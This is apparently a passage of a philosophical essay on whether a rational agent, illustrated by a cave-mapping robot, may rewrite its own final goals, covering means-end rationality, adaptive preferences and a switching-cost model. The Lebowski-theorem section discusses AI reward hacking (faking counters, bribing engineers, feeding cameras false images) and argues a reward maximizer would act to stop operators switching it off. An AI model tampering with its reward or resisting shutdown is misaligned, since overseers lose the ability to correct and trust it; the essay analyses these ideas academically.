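The argument also leaves out the switching cost. The robot wants to save energy both before and after the change, so the 5 units it spends on the rewrite set back a goal it never gives up, and when it spends them, they don't get it anything it wants. Losing the cave map may be excusable because the robot will no longer want the map, but it will still want the energy. Whether this waste makes the robot irrational depends on the rule. The rule about necessary means doesn't cover waste, while a rule to maximize expected utility forbids it. The argument is therefore strongest when k is zero.

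Most of the disagreement is about step 2. Critics think that while the agent still has goal A, keeping A is one of the means required to achieve it.

### Taking the means or dropping the end

The answer depends partly on what the means-end rule tells an agent to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* uses the example of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Let I mean that he intends the end, N that he believes the means is necessary, and M that he intends the means. If O(…) stands for "rationality requires that …", there are two ways to write the rule:

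$$\text{narrow scope: } (I \wedge N) \rightarrow O(M) \qquad\qquad \text{wide scope: } O\big((I \wedge N) \rightarrow M\big)$$

On the narrow-scope reading, because the ruler intends to stay in power and believes he must kill his rival to do so, rationality requires him to intend the murder. On the wide-scope reading, rationality requires only that he not have this intention and belief without also intending the murder. He can comply by intending to kill his rival, by no longer intending to stay in power, or by no longer believing that he has to kill anyone. Many philosophers prefer the wide-scope reading because it doesn't imply that rationality requires the ruler to intend a murder.

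The wide-scope reading helps the timing argument, because an agent can comply with the rule by dropping the end. A robot that no longer intends to map the caves satisfies the rule as fully as one that buys more pumps.

Critics raise the symmetry objection, which is that the wide-scope reading treats all three ways of complying as equally good when they don't seem to be. Suppose the robot avoids buying pumps by persuading itself, against the evidence, that it can map a flooded cave without them. It is now coherent, but this seems less rational than buying the pumps or giving up the map. The critics add that giving up an end looks more like escaping the requirement than complying with it. Jonathan Way, John Brunero and Sam Shpall have replied to some versions of the objection.

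The symmetry objection probably does little harm to the timing argument, which depends only on a weaker result: the robot could escape the requirement to buy pumps by giving up the map, without violating anything. Similarly, a driver who sells her car escapes the duty to insure it, and nobody would accuse her of driving uninsured.

The wide-scope reading has another difficulty when an agent can't change its ends. If the ruler can't stop intending to stay in power and can't change his belief, the only way he can comply is to intend the murder. If he ought to be coherent, and ought to do whatever coherence requires, then he ought to intend the murder, which is the conclusion the wide-scope reading was meant to avoid.

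Michael Bratman replies that we have a reason to be coherent only because we have a reason to govern ourselves. He thinks a person who can't revise an end is not governing himself in that area of his life, and so has no reason to be coherent there. Brunero answers that someone who doesn't know his end is fixed could reflect carefully and decide to intend the means. This seems to be self-government even though he couldn't have given up the end.

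An agent that must use resources to rewrite its goals falls between the ruler who can change his mind and the one who can't. Our robot can stop wanting the cave map by using 5 units. If the rewrite took 5,000 units, the robot could still comply with the rule by giving up the goal, but hardly anyone would recommend it. Neither reading of the rule accounts for the resources needed to comply, so we can't use either to work out how many units mapping the caves must take before switching goals is worthwhile.

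### The moment of choosing

In an online discussion after the paper's publication, one critic adapted its example of Marian, who has the goal of painting a wall blue. The job takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish the wall. She knows this and doesn't press the button.

According to the timing argument, Marian is never irrational, because on the first day she paints and on the second she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic replied that she goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps the goal. On this view, she is irrational because she fails to take a necessary means, whatever she wants on the second day.

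Southan, Ward and Semler anticipated a version of this, which they call the delay objection. They agree that an agent would normally be means-irrational if it made sure now that it would later lack the means it needs. Marian, for example, would be irrational if she threw away her brushes on the first day. But they think a goal is a special kind of means. If Marian threw away her brushes, she would wake up on the second day with a goal she couldn't achieve, but if she gave up the goal instead, she would never fail at a goal she still had.

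Marian never fails at a goal while she has it, but the critic's point was that this doesn't show she is rational. A person can act irrationally on Monday even if nothing goes wrong until later. She can also act irrationally and still succeed, for example if a stranger finds her brushes and returns them.

The answer may also apply to too many cases. Suppose the robot destroys itself at noon, for no reason, with the map half finished. It has no goals afterwards, so it never fails at a goal it still has. Yet destroying itself seems means-irrational. If it is, losing the goal before the failure isn't enough to excuse an agent. A defender could consistently reply that pointless self-destruction isn't means-irrational either, but the resulting rule would forbid much less than most people expect.

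The timing argument is more plausible when deciding to give up a goal and losing it are the same event. A person often gives up a plan just by deciding to, so there may be no moment at which she both has the plan and refuses what it requires. The robot's rewrite, however, might take an hour, during which it still has A, knows that the map depends on A, and is working to delete A. On either reading of the means-end rule, this looks incoherent as long as the robot still intends to finish the map. If it dropped that intention before it began the rewrite, then it had already given up the goal in the relevant sense, and the rewrite only updated its memory.

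### An agent that adds up the whole future

Another critic approached the problem from computer science and described the agent as a calculation. Let s be the current state, which includes the agent's current utility function, and let W(s, a) be what the agent predicts will happen if it takes action a. The agent then chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a U\big(s,\, W(s,a)\big).$$

Whether the agent keeps its goal depends on how far ahead W predicts. Suppose the agent wants paperclips and has two actions that each make 10 of them today, but one also changes its goal from paperclips to cakes. If W predicts only the next state, both actions score 10, so the agent is indifferent between them. If W predicts the whole future, and the agent could make 10 paperclips a day for five days, keeping the goal scores 50 and changing it scores 10. The critic concluded that the timing problem arises only for extremely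 short-sighted agents, since looking even two steps ahead would usually make an agent keep its goal.

Southan replied that it makes no difference how far ahead the agent looks. The argument is about whether an agent would be irrational for giving up its goal. It is not about any particular utility function, and it doesn't predict what an agent will do.

The critic then asked Southan to count the failures in Ronya's case. If she keeps her goal, she eats the cake on Tuesday and there are no failures. If she abandons it, she declines the cake, which is one failure. Southan counted no failures either way. He said Ronya fails by "the goal" but not by "her goal", because by Tuesday it is no longer hers. He conceded that cake was not the best example.

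One way to write down the disagreement is to let $F_t$ be 1 if the agent fails at goal A at time t, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $H_t$ be 1 if the agent still has A at that time, and 0 if it doesn't. The two sides are then counting different things:

$$\text{the critic: } \sum_t F_t \qquad\qquad \text{Southan: } \sum_t H_t F_t.$$

For Ronya on Tuesday, $F_t$ is 1 and $H_t$ is 0, so the critic counts one failure and Southan counts none.

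If an agent tried to minimize Southan's sum, it would have a reason to abandon a goal whenever it expected to fail at it, before it failed. A bad enough flood would then count in favour of changing goals, but Southan claims only that changing them is permissible. He rejected a comparison with the hedonistic agents that Everitt and colleagues describe, which rewrite their goals to make them easy to satisfy. He said that giving up a goal need not satisfy anything, and that his point was only that it doesn't dissatisfy anything. The sum is best understood as a record of when an agent has broken the rule, not as something the agent wants to keep low.

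Both sides can agree that an agent that maximizes a fixed function of the whole future will not choose to abandon its goal on a dry morning. They differ about whether having a goal means being that kind of agent. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, which leaves open what the agent thinks of a future in which it no longer has that intention. A third commenter objected that this makes a goal too unlike a desire. If someone tells her boss that her goal is to finish a report, but she has no desire to finish it, we would doubt that she really has the goal. On this view, a real goal includes some mechanism that steers the agent towards decisions it expects to achieve the goal, and therefore away from deciding to drop it.

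Southan agreed that this was the issue he needed to say more about, and said he was writing another paper on it. He explained that the name "timing problem" was left over from an earlier draft. His supervisor had persuaded him that timing was not the real issue, and he had changed the argument but kept the title. The supervisor seems right, because nobody disputes the order of events. The parties disagree about whether an agent that has a goal today must care how well that goal will be met after the agent gives it up. An agent that does care has a reason to preserve its goal, which comes from the content of what it wants.

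### Permitted and likely

Southan and his co-authors claim only that an agent can drop its goals without being irrational, not that a rational agent probably will. Similarly, a shopkeeper can legally give away all her stock tomorrow, but we wouldn't expect her to do it.

This limits what the argument can achieve against goal preservation, which is a claim about what rational agents tend to do. They tend to do what helps them, even where no rule requires it. A traveller to Alaska isn't irrational if she refuses to fly, but she will probably fly if it is cheaper and quicker than the other route. Since Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, rational agents could still tend to keep their goals even if the timing argument succeeds. Its success would, however, refute the stronger claim that an agent must keep its goals to be instrumentally rational.

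In the online discussion, one commenter gave other reasons to expect AI systems to protect their goals. The commenter argued that people already judge the future more or less by their present values, that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't, and that current systems seem somewhat like people in this respect. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it relies on assumptions about which agents people will build. It therefore supports a less general conclusion than the one Omohundro and Bostrom wanted, which was about almost any superintelligence, however alien.

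The usual reasoning has another gap when an agent has several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses the argument that AI systems will resist being switched off because staying on helps with so many goals. It points out that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals but not with all its final goals taken together, since the agent may also care about human preferences. The same applies to keeping a goal. Keeping A helps with the cave map, but the robot also cares about its energy and equipment, and A might lead it to risk both. However, the robot can usually leave the caves alone without deleting A, so this gap seldom makes a rewrite worthwhile.

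### When the goal itself can be at fault

So far, nobody in the dispute has asked whether cave maps are worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two families of theories about what an agent has reason to do. On a desire-based theory, an agent has reason to do what would best satisfy its strongest present intrinsic desires as a whole. On a value-based theory, which ends it has reason to pursue depends on what is valuable, regardless of what it wants. In the entry's example, a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button to press. Pressing it would be perfectly coherent, and he ought to press it on a desire-based theory, but presumably not on a value-based one.

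A value-based theory lets the cost of pursuing a goal count against the goal itself. If 60 units of energy could do something much more valuable than finishing a cave map, the robot has a reason to care less about cave maps. But if the map is very valuable, perhaps because a town needs it to find clean water, the robot should keep the goal even if finishing the map takes 60 units and the robot would be happier on the footpaths.

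The philosopher Karin Edvardsson Björnberg asks in *Setting and Revising Goals* (2016) when an agent should reconsider a goal it has adopted. She starts from the purpose of goals, which is to guide an agent's actions over time and help it get more of what it wants in the long run. Goals can do this only if they are fairly stable. For example, a city that reconsidered its climate target every month could not use the target to decide which power station to build.

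Stability does not justify keeping every goal, however. Edvardsson Björnberg discusses two kinds of consideration that can justify revising a goal, one about whether the agent can achieve it and the other about whether it is still desirable. A goal that the agent can neither achieve nor meaningfully approach is a clear candidate for change. By contrast, Sweden may never reach its road safety goal of no deaths or serious injuries, but it can get closer, and the goal can guide its decisions about roads and speed limits in the meantime. Likewise, if a flood closes the lower caves, the robot can still map the galleries above the water and get closer to a complete map, even if it never finishes one.

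When a goal takes too many resources to pursue, the problem fits most naturally under desirability. At 60 units the robot can still finish mapping the caves, but only by using up energy it needs for its other goals. This kind of conflict is a good reason for a city to revise a target, because the city adopted the target for the sake of other things, such as its residents' health. The reason is harder to apply to a goal that the agent has for its own sake. If we judge such a goal by how well it fits with the agent's other wants, we are using the present-goal standard again, and under that standard the robot should stop work on the caves but need not stop wanting the map. To conclude that it should also stop wanting the map, we need some way to say that the want itself is mistaken.

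In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a general AI may well come to modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it can operate without human supervision, but philosophers often mean that the agent decides for itself what its goal will be. Totschnig notes that most writers on the long-term future of AI think no artificial agent could rationally do this, because changing its final goal would work against that goal. He argues that they rely on questionable assumptions about the nature of goals and values.

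This might happen to the cave robot. Its goal refers to "a complete map of the caves", and its designers gave it a simple idea of what a cave is. As it learns more geology, it discovers that the caves have no clear edge, because they narrow into millimetre-wide cracks that run for miles through the rock. The robot has to decide whether a complete map includes the cracks. The present-goal standard can't settle this, because the present goal was written in terms that no longer fit what the robot knows. Whatever the robot decides, its goal will no longer be exactly the one its designers gave it.

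It is debatable whether this counts as a change of final goal, since one could say that the robot has only worked out what its old goal meant. The test in the first section doesn't count a flip in preferences that new knowledge explains, so by that test many changes brought about by better understanding would be new beliefs about an old goal. Totschnig's view is most distinctive when the robot's new understanding convinces it that the old goal was confused or pointless, and it then adopts another. This requires that the robot's understanding can affect what it wants as well as how it pursues it. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis would deny that understanding inevitably has this effect.

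*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a published response to Totschnig, points out that AI researchers don't all mean the same thing by a goal. In planning programs, a goal is usually a description of a state of the world, which the program either brings about or doesn't. Such a program's goal might be to have enough paperclips, while a utility maximizer's would be to have as many as possible. Planning programs don't necessarily have a final goal. There is no widely agreed mechanism for them to add new goals to choose from, or for a utility maximizer to derive a new final utility function. Totschnig's fully autonomous agent may therefore be possible in principle, but neither tradition has an accepted design for one yet.

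Even if someone built a robot that revised its final goals as it came to understand them better, a flood alone would not give it this kind of reason to give up mapping caves. The robot would learn from the flood that the caves are hard to map, but nothing about what a cave is or whether a map of one is worth wanting. It might drop the goal in dry weather after reading a geology book, yet keep it through a severe flood.

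## Judging the change by how satisfied the agent will be

Under the present-goal standard, the flood gave the robot a reason to stop working on the cave map but no reason to stop wanting it. The later-goal standard can give the robot a reason to stop wanting the map, because it measures how well the robot satisfies whatever goals it ends up with. An agent that judges itself this way can satisfy its goals by changing either the world or the goals, and it will do whichever is easier.

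Suppose that after switching to B the robot would value a finished footpath map at 40 points, as much as it values the cave map now. On a dry morning, finishing the caves scores 40 − 10 = 30 and switching scores 40 − 8 − 5 = 27, so the robot keeps mapping the caves. After the flood, finishing the caves scores −20 and switching still scores 27, so it switches. By its present goals, the same switch scored −13. Both standards subtract the 13 units of energy, and they differ only in whether they count the value of a footpath map the robot doesn't want yet.

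In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke finds the same choice in preference utilitarianism, the moral theory that an action is good if it maximizes the overall satisfaction of preferences. A preference counts as satisfied when what the person prefers comes about, even if they never find out and feel nothing. If Ann has a banana and would prefer an apple, we can fetch her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. Most utilitarians have fetching the apple in mind, but neither option is better according to the theory as stated.

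### The Lebowski theorem

The best-known version of this idea for artificial agents is a joke by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who proposed in a tweet that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function". A reward function is the rule that turns what happens into the score a machine tries to maximize. Bach called this the Lebowski theorem, after the contented layabout in the film *The Big Lebowski*. Handelman (2018) reposted it on a security site that April in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*.

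Bach was responding to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post about the tweet, argues that the AI would instead foresee how long and difficult that project would be, and would alter itself so that it no longer cared about paperclips. The post also quotes an earlier version of the idea from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*. In the novel, a dim machine does what its owner tells it to do, while a clever one first works out whether it would be easier to do the task or get out of it. Some machines pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them alone.

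Despite its name, the theorem has no proof, and it depends on at least three assumptions about the machine.

The machine must value the reward signal itself rather than what the signal is supposed to measure. If its goal is to have more paperclips, a counter that falsely reads a trillion does not help it achieve that goal.

Tampering must also be feasible. A machine has no reason to take an action that would maximize its reward if it doesn't know the action would do so. Even if it does know, the counter may be in a locked room on another continent, and making paperclips could then be easier.

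Once the machine has its high score, it must also need nothing more to keep it. If somebody might reset the counter, the machine still has to guard against that.

The word "harder" also introduces the assumption that the agent prefers to avoid effort, which is true only if it wants to save that effort for something. A machine that cared only about its score, and could get the same score with the same certainty by either route, would have no reason to prefer the easier one. The theorem is more plausible when tampering gives a higher or more certain score, as it often would.

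### Maximizing a reward and maximizing a utility function

Much of the disagreement about Bach's joke comes from running together two kinds of agent. Let π be a plan, x the state of the world that results from it, and r the reward that reaches the agent. The agents choose as follows:

$$\text{utility maximizer: } \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[U(x)\mid\pi] \qquad\qquad \text{reward maximizer: } \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[r\mid\pi].$$

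Like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, the utility maximizer applies its current U to its own model of the world, so it gains nothing by planning to use a different U later. The reward maximizer has no such function. Its reward comes from a mechanism outside the part of it that makes decisions. That mechanism is part of the world, so the agent can learn about it and change it.

Suppose the cave robot carries a counter that adds a point for every metre of gallery it maps. A utility maximizer that wants the galleries mapped will leave the counter alone, because it predicts that typing in a large number would not get them mapped. A reward maximizer will type in the number if it can, but it may behave much like the utility maximizer for months, until it learns how the counter works.

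However, a reward maximizer that tampers with its counter has not changed its final goal. It wants a high reading both before and after, so the tampering meets the present-goal standard too. Bach's joke is about the later-goal standard only on the blog post's reading, in which the AI rewrites what it wants. Rewriting its goals would appeal to the AI in advance only if it were like Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, which values each future step by the goals it will have at that step.

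The term "reward function" can obscure whether a machine is rewarded for the number of paperclips or for a reading of that number. Towards Data Science's *Refutation of The Lebowski Theorem of Artificial Superintelligence* starts with a machine whose "reward function" gives higher rewards for more paperclips in the universe. Taken literally, this function depends on the actual paperclips, so the machine gains nothing by faking the count. Bach's prediction applies only to a machine whose reward depends on a reading it can fake.

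### The case for taking the joke seriously

Most AI safety researchers reject the Lebowski theorem, but some people have tried to give it a fair hearing in online discussions. In the sympathetic version, an AI clever enough to cause a catastrophe on the way to a high score, such as taking the planet apart for raw materials, could probably reach that score sooner and at less risk by bribing an engineer to edit its code, feeding its cameras false pictures, or flipping the right bits in its own memory. It would therefore take one of these easier routes instead of causing the catastrophe.

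The usual reply is that an advanced AI would understand that a flipped bit isn't a paperclip. Defenders of the theorem think it is wishful to suppose that a machine would care about the "real" goal when its designers only ever rewarded the score. They also think the other side's position is inconsistent. If a machine can grasp what winning at chess really means so robustly that it refuses every way of cheating, it should be just as easy to get it to grasp what "don't hurt anyone" means, and there would be little left to worry about.

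The charge of inconsistency seems weak. A machine may understand what its designers meant and still not want it. It might want something they never intended, such as boards covered with tiny chess pieces, and protect that goal from tampering just as firmly. It will resist tampering if it wants almost anything in the outside world, but its designers need it to want one particular thing.

The point about what designers reward is stronger, but it assumes that a system that learns from rewards will come to want rewards. It may instead come to want something that accompanied reward during training. If it never tried tampering with its reward counter in training, it was never rewarded for doing so, and it may have little interest in it. Similarly, many people choose to pursue a doctorate rather than take heroin, even though they know heroin would give them more pleasure.

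Critics of the theorem can't rule out reward maximizers, though, and some people have suggested that reward maximizers would be relatively safe. On this view, a system that learns to tamper with its reward has no further use for greater intelligence, so it stalls before it becomes dangerous. A little progress in making rewards harder to hack could then be worse than none, because the system might become dangerous before it stalls.

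This assumes that the satisfied machine needs nothing more, which is probably the weakest of the three assumptions. Suppose a machine has fixed its signal at the maximum and collects 1 point a day. If there is a one-in-ten chance each day that its operators will switch it off, it can expect to collect about 10 points in total. If it can cut that chance to one in a thousand, it can expect about 1,000. Unless it cares very little about the future, it has a strong reason to stop them from switching it off.

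One proposed solution is that the machine could also tamper with its own predictions so that it is certain it will survive. But it would have to use its current predictions to decide whether to do this, and they imply that false confidence would not help keep the reward coming. A machine that did tamper with its predictions, or that cared only about the next few minutes, would be easy to switch off. Its developers would then presumably build one that was harder to distract, because they wanted a machine that does useful work.

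Banning the obvious tricks doesn't fully solve the problem. An agent that refuses to tamper may still take the easiest shortcut that it doesn't regard as tampering. For example, a paperclip maker might conclude that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, and stop making them.

### Sour grapes and character planning

People also come to want what they can get. In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made the fox the standard example of an adaptive preference, a preference that has adjusted to the options available.

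The fox did not have to make a mistake about the grapes. In a preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour grapes*, the philosopher Richard Holton points out that the fox could simply have stopped wanting them, or even formed a desire not to eat them. He would then believe nothing false, and his desire would be satisfied. If satisfying desires is all that matters, this should be as good as getting the grapes. The title chapter opens with a similar remark by S.-C. Kolm that the fox would be a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the fruit.

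Elster contrasts the fox with someone who practises character planning, deliberately shaping his desires to fit what is possible. A Stoic might do this because he also wants to have only desires that the world can meet. The fox has no such plan, and his desires change through a process he doesn't notice. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) reports other differences that Elster saw. Sour grapes usually involves running down what one can't have and tends to go further than necessary, whereas character planning usually involves thinking better of what one can have and can stop at the right point.

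It is harder to say why only the fox has gone wrong. Colburn finds three explanations in Elster and rejects them all as they stand. The first is that the fox's change is purely causal, but presumably the Stoic's has causes too. The second is that the fox's change is unconscious, but most of us also come to want ordinary things, such as lunch, unconsciously. The third is that the Stoic's change is guided by his higher-order desires, meaning his desires about his own desires. But an oppressed wife may want not to mind washing the dishes, and she may have that higher-order desire because she has so few options.

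Colburn's answer is that the fox's preference has a covert explanation, meaning one that would stop being the explanation if the fox knew about it. The fox can't think "I believe these grapes are sour because I can't reach them" and go on believing it for that reason. The same is true of an audience that wants ice cream because a cinema flashed hidden adverts at it. Luc Bovens instead distinguishes sour grapes from character planning by the result, arguing in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences.

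The cave robot does well on Colburn's test because the change can work without anything about it being hidden from the robot. The robot can record that it replaced A with B because the caves had flooded, read the record every morning, and still want the footpaths.

People usually can't change their goals so easily. Elster came to think he had been too enthusiastic about people's power to choose their characters, because some states can't be brought about by trying. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake, and someone who tries to forget a lover keeps thinking about them. For a person, then, the switching cost k may be very high, and trying to switch may make things worse.

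### In defence of wanting less

Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational. His test is whether the person would endorse the preference if she reflected on it. She needn't have acquired it by reflection, or ever have reflected on it.

In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey adds that critics have mixed up several different changes. He distinguishes five, and the table illustrates each with a caver who can no longer reach a flooded gallery.

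| Change | The caver after the flood |
|---|---|
| Moral disapproval | She still wants to map the gallery but thinks it would be wrong to act on the wish |
| Resignation | She still wants to map it but has come to feel that her wishes don't count |
| Hellenistic adaptation | She no longer wants to map it, because wanting to was not making her happy |
| Sour grapes | She believes, without evidence, that the gallery isn't worth anyone's time |
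| Habitual distaste | She dwells on the mud and cold whenever she thinks of it, but the wish is still there |

Only Hellenistic adaptation is the kind of goal change the robot was considering. Breakey names it after the Stoics and Epicureans, and he applies it to desires that are unlikely to be fulfilled, including those that also take too much time, effort and money to pursue. He insists that the person must stop wanting the thing, not just stop pursuing it. If the gallery drains, a caver with habitual distaste will soon admit that she always wanted to go back, while one who has really adapted may not care.

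He defends the change mainly by its effect on happiness. An unfulfilled desire causes anxiety and then disappointment. Some desires are unpleasant simply to have, like an itch. A desire that keeps going unfulfilled also competes with others that might be fulfilled. He denies that the result must be a small, timid life, since a person can keep a very demanding ambition if she learns to value pursuing it as well as achieving it.

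These are good reasons, but most of them don't depend on the later-goal standard. The caver already wants to be happy, and wanting the gallery makes her unhappy, so her present goals give her a reason to get rid of that desire. The flood has made the desire painful to have as well as hard to pursue. This resembles Bostrom's storage exception, except that the desire causes misery instead of using up memory. A robot that feels no frustration would not have this reason. The later-goal standard is needed only to justify giving up a harmless desire just because another would be easier to satisfy.

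Breakey thinks a woman in an illiberal society may reasonably adapt by coming to prefer not to have a career, and that other people should respect this when they ask for her consent. But in his view, her preference gives them no reason to close careers to her daughters. He also thinks that many of the worst cases in the literature, such as women who put up with abuse, are cases of resignation rather than adaptation, because the women still hate the abuse but think they have to accept it.

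### Wanting whatever is already the case

Zinke gives two cases in which changing someone's preferences seems right. A teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice, and lessons won't help, so her parents try to interest her in painting or sport. A couple can afford only one honeymoon, but one wants the sea and the other the mountains. In both cases, nobody can satisfy all the preferences as they stand.

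One might object that people also have preferences about their preferences. If the teenager wants nobody to meddle with her dream, her parents frustrate that wish by meddling. Zinke replies that they could change the higher-order wish first and the dream second, so that no wish is frustrated while she still has it. This is close to Southan's defence of Ronya, who declined the cake only after she had stopped wanting it, and it will not persuade anyone who thinks the teenager's present wishes should decide whether the first change is made. Zinke allows one exception, a preference that nobody interfere with that very preference, because there is no separate wish to change first. Even then, enough satisfaction elsewhere could outweigh the frustration of that preference.

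The more serious objection uses Zinke's example of a preference adjustment machine, which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will strongly want it to be even. Her preferences would be almost as satisfied as they could be, so the theory seems to require us to plug everybody into the machine.

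The same thing happens to the robot once it can write any goal it likes. Suppose goal C is that a mountain should exist, and the robot would value this at 40 points. Satisfying C takes no energy, so switching to it scores 40 − 5 = 35. That beats both the 27 points for the footpaths and the 30 for finishing the caves on a dry morning, so the robot would give up cave maps before there was any flood. If it can also choose how strongly to want the mountain, it can set the value at 4,000, and then almost no switching cost would stop it from switching.

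Elster raises the related problem that if an agent's preferences can adapt to anything, every outcome will satisfy them, so aiming to satisfy them gives no guidance about what to do. The robot can arrange to be pleased whether it pumps out the caves or lets them fill. Elster also thinks that satisfying an adapted preference isn't good enough, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

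A reader can accept all this, and Zinke tells those who don't mind the machine that the rest of her paper will not interest them. An agent that cared only about being satisfied would be making no mistake by its own standards. But that agent never cared about cave maps for their own sake, as we supposed the robot did. Its one lasting aim was to have satisfied goals, and the maps were a means to that.

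For everyone else, the later-goal standard needs a limit. Zinke considers a rule of satisfying people's actual preferences first and changing them only when satisfying them is impossible. This rule allows the teenager's painting lessons and rules out the machine. But a cave map that takes 60 units is still possible, so the rule would have the robot keep its goal unless the cave flooded completely. Zinke also doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify the rule. The natural reasons for it are that people should shape their own preferences, or that too much change would destroy who they are, and neither concerns how many preferences end up satisfied.

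Limits on how the change may come about don't help much here. The robot can choose goal C openly and without any false belief, so there is no covert influence. If it reflects afterwards, it will endorse C, because by then it wants C. Bruckner's test has more force if the robot reflects using a higher-order goal that the rewrite left unchanged, such as wanting to do something useful. But the robot already had that goal before the rewrite, so this part of the judgement uses the present-goal standard.

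A designer could instead let the robot choose only between A and B and fix the value of each finished map at 40. The robot then works underground in dry weather and on the footpaths after the flood, as it did at the start of the section. This works because someone other than the robot has decided which goals are worth having and how much each should count. The remaining option is a mixed standard, which lets the robot consider any goal but gives its present goals some weight in the choice.

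## Calculating the point at which switching pays

A mixed standard is a weighted average of the present-goal standard and the later-goal standard. The weight on the robot's present goals, w, ranges from 0 (the later-goal standard alone) to 1 (the present-goal standard alone). Given a value for w, we can calculate the switching threshold d*, the pursuit cost above which changing the goal scores better than keeping it.

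The following model is a simplified illustration for the cave robot, not a published result. Let $V_A$ be the value of achieving goal A, before subtracting the pursuit cost d. Let $V_B$ be the value of pursuing goal B, by the standard of goal B, after subtracting the energy B takes. Let r be the net value, by the standard of goal A, of what the robot ends up with if it pursues B.

If the robot keeps A and pursues it, its present and later goals are the same, so the weights make no difference. If it switches, its present goals value the result at r, its later goals value it at $V_B$, and the switch itself takes k. The two scores are

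$$\text{keep } A:\; V_A - d \qquad\qquad \text{switch to } B:\; w\,r + (1-w)\,V_B - k.$$

Switching scores higher once d rises above the value that makes them equal:

$$d^* = V_A - w\,r - (1-w)\,V_B + k.$$

The weights don't apply to k because the model assumes that the robot cares equally about energy before and after the change.

Suppose a finished cave map is worth 100 points to a robot with goal A, so $V_A$ is 100. A footpath map would be worth 68 points to a robot with goal B, and 18 to a robot that still has goal A but likes maps in general. Making the footpath map takes 8 points of energy, so subtracting 8 from each value gives a $V_B$ of 60 and an r of 10. Suppose also that rewriting the robot's goal takes 15 points of energy.

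| Weight on present goals (w) | Score for switching | d* by the formula | What the robot does as the caves get harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 55 | Switches at 55 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 80 | Switches at 80 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 90 | At 90, could equally well switch or leave the caves with A intact |
| 1 | −5 | 105 | Leaves the caves at 90 and never switches |

The formula fails in the last row because it compares switching only with continuing to map the caves. The robot could also map the footpaths without adopting B, and this would score 10 by its present goals. At w = 1, switching scores −5 however bad the flood is, so this third option is always better.

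The same alternative also limits the mixed standard. Switching has to score more than r, which means that

$$(1-w)(V_B - r) > k, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w < 1 - \frac{k}{V_B - r}.$$

With these numbers the limit is 1 − 15/50 = 0.7. A robot that gives its present goals more weight than this will stop work on the caves when they become too difficult, but no level of difficulty will make it change its goal. So we have to check w before we calculate d*.

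The robot from the earlier sections valued either map at 40 points under the goal that favoured it, needed 8 units to map the footpaths and could rewrite itself for 5, so its threshold is 13 + 40w. When w = 0, the threshold is 13, which is why the robot stayed underground when the caves took 10 units and left when they took 60. But it could also stop work and score 0. Switching scores 27 − 40w, so the robot will switch only if w is below 0.675. If it could instead map the galleries above the water for a net 11 points, w would have to be below 0.4. The more an agent can still achieve under its old goal, the more weight it must give its later goals for a rewrite to be worthwhile.

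### Leaving a goal unachieved

Some planning programs already use this kind of arithmetic to decide when to leave a goal alone, in effect with w fixed at 1. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, study programs with "soft" goals, which a plan may achieve or not. The utility of a plan π is the total value of the soft goals it achieves, minus what the plan costs:

$$u(\pi) = \sum_{p\,:\,\pi \text{ achieves } p} u(p) - c(\pi).$$

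If the only goal is a cave map worth 100, the program makes the map when the cheapest way to make it costs less than 100. If it costs more, the best plan is to do nothing, which scores 0.

An agent with several goals must weigh each one against what it adds to the cost of the whole plan. Suppose two galleries in the lower caves are worth 40 points each, reaching the caves takes 60 points, and mapping each gallery takes another 5. Neither gallery is worth the trip by itself, since 40 − 65 = −25, but mapping both gives 80 − 70 = 10. If the flood raises the cost of reaching the caves to 75, the total falls to −5 and the program drops both goals at once.

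Keyder and Geffner show that a program needs no special machinery to make these decisions. They replace each soft goal p with a compulsory one, which the program can satisfy in either of two ways at the end of its plan. It can "collect" p for nothing if p is true, or "forgo" p at a cost of u(p) if p is false. The cost of the extended plan is then

$$c(\pi') = -u(\pi) + \sum_p u(p).$$

The last term is the same for every plan, so the lowest-cost extended plan contains the plan with the highest utility. Keyder and Geffner tested this translation on 110 problems from planning competitions. An ordinary planner working on the translated problems found the best plan in nearly nine out of ten, almost three times as many as the best planner designed for soft goals did.

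The loss from giving up the goal is just the value of the map that the robot doesn't make. The threshold formula already includes that loss in $V_A$, so adding it to the switching cost k as well would count it twice.

The program doesn't change its final goal when it forgoes the cave map. The value u(p) stays at 100, so the program goes back to the caves if the water drains.

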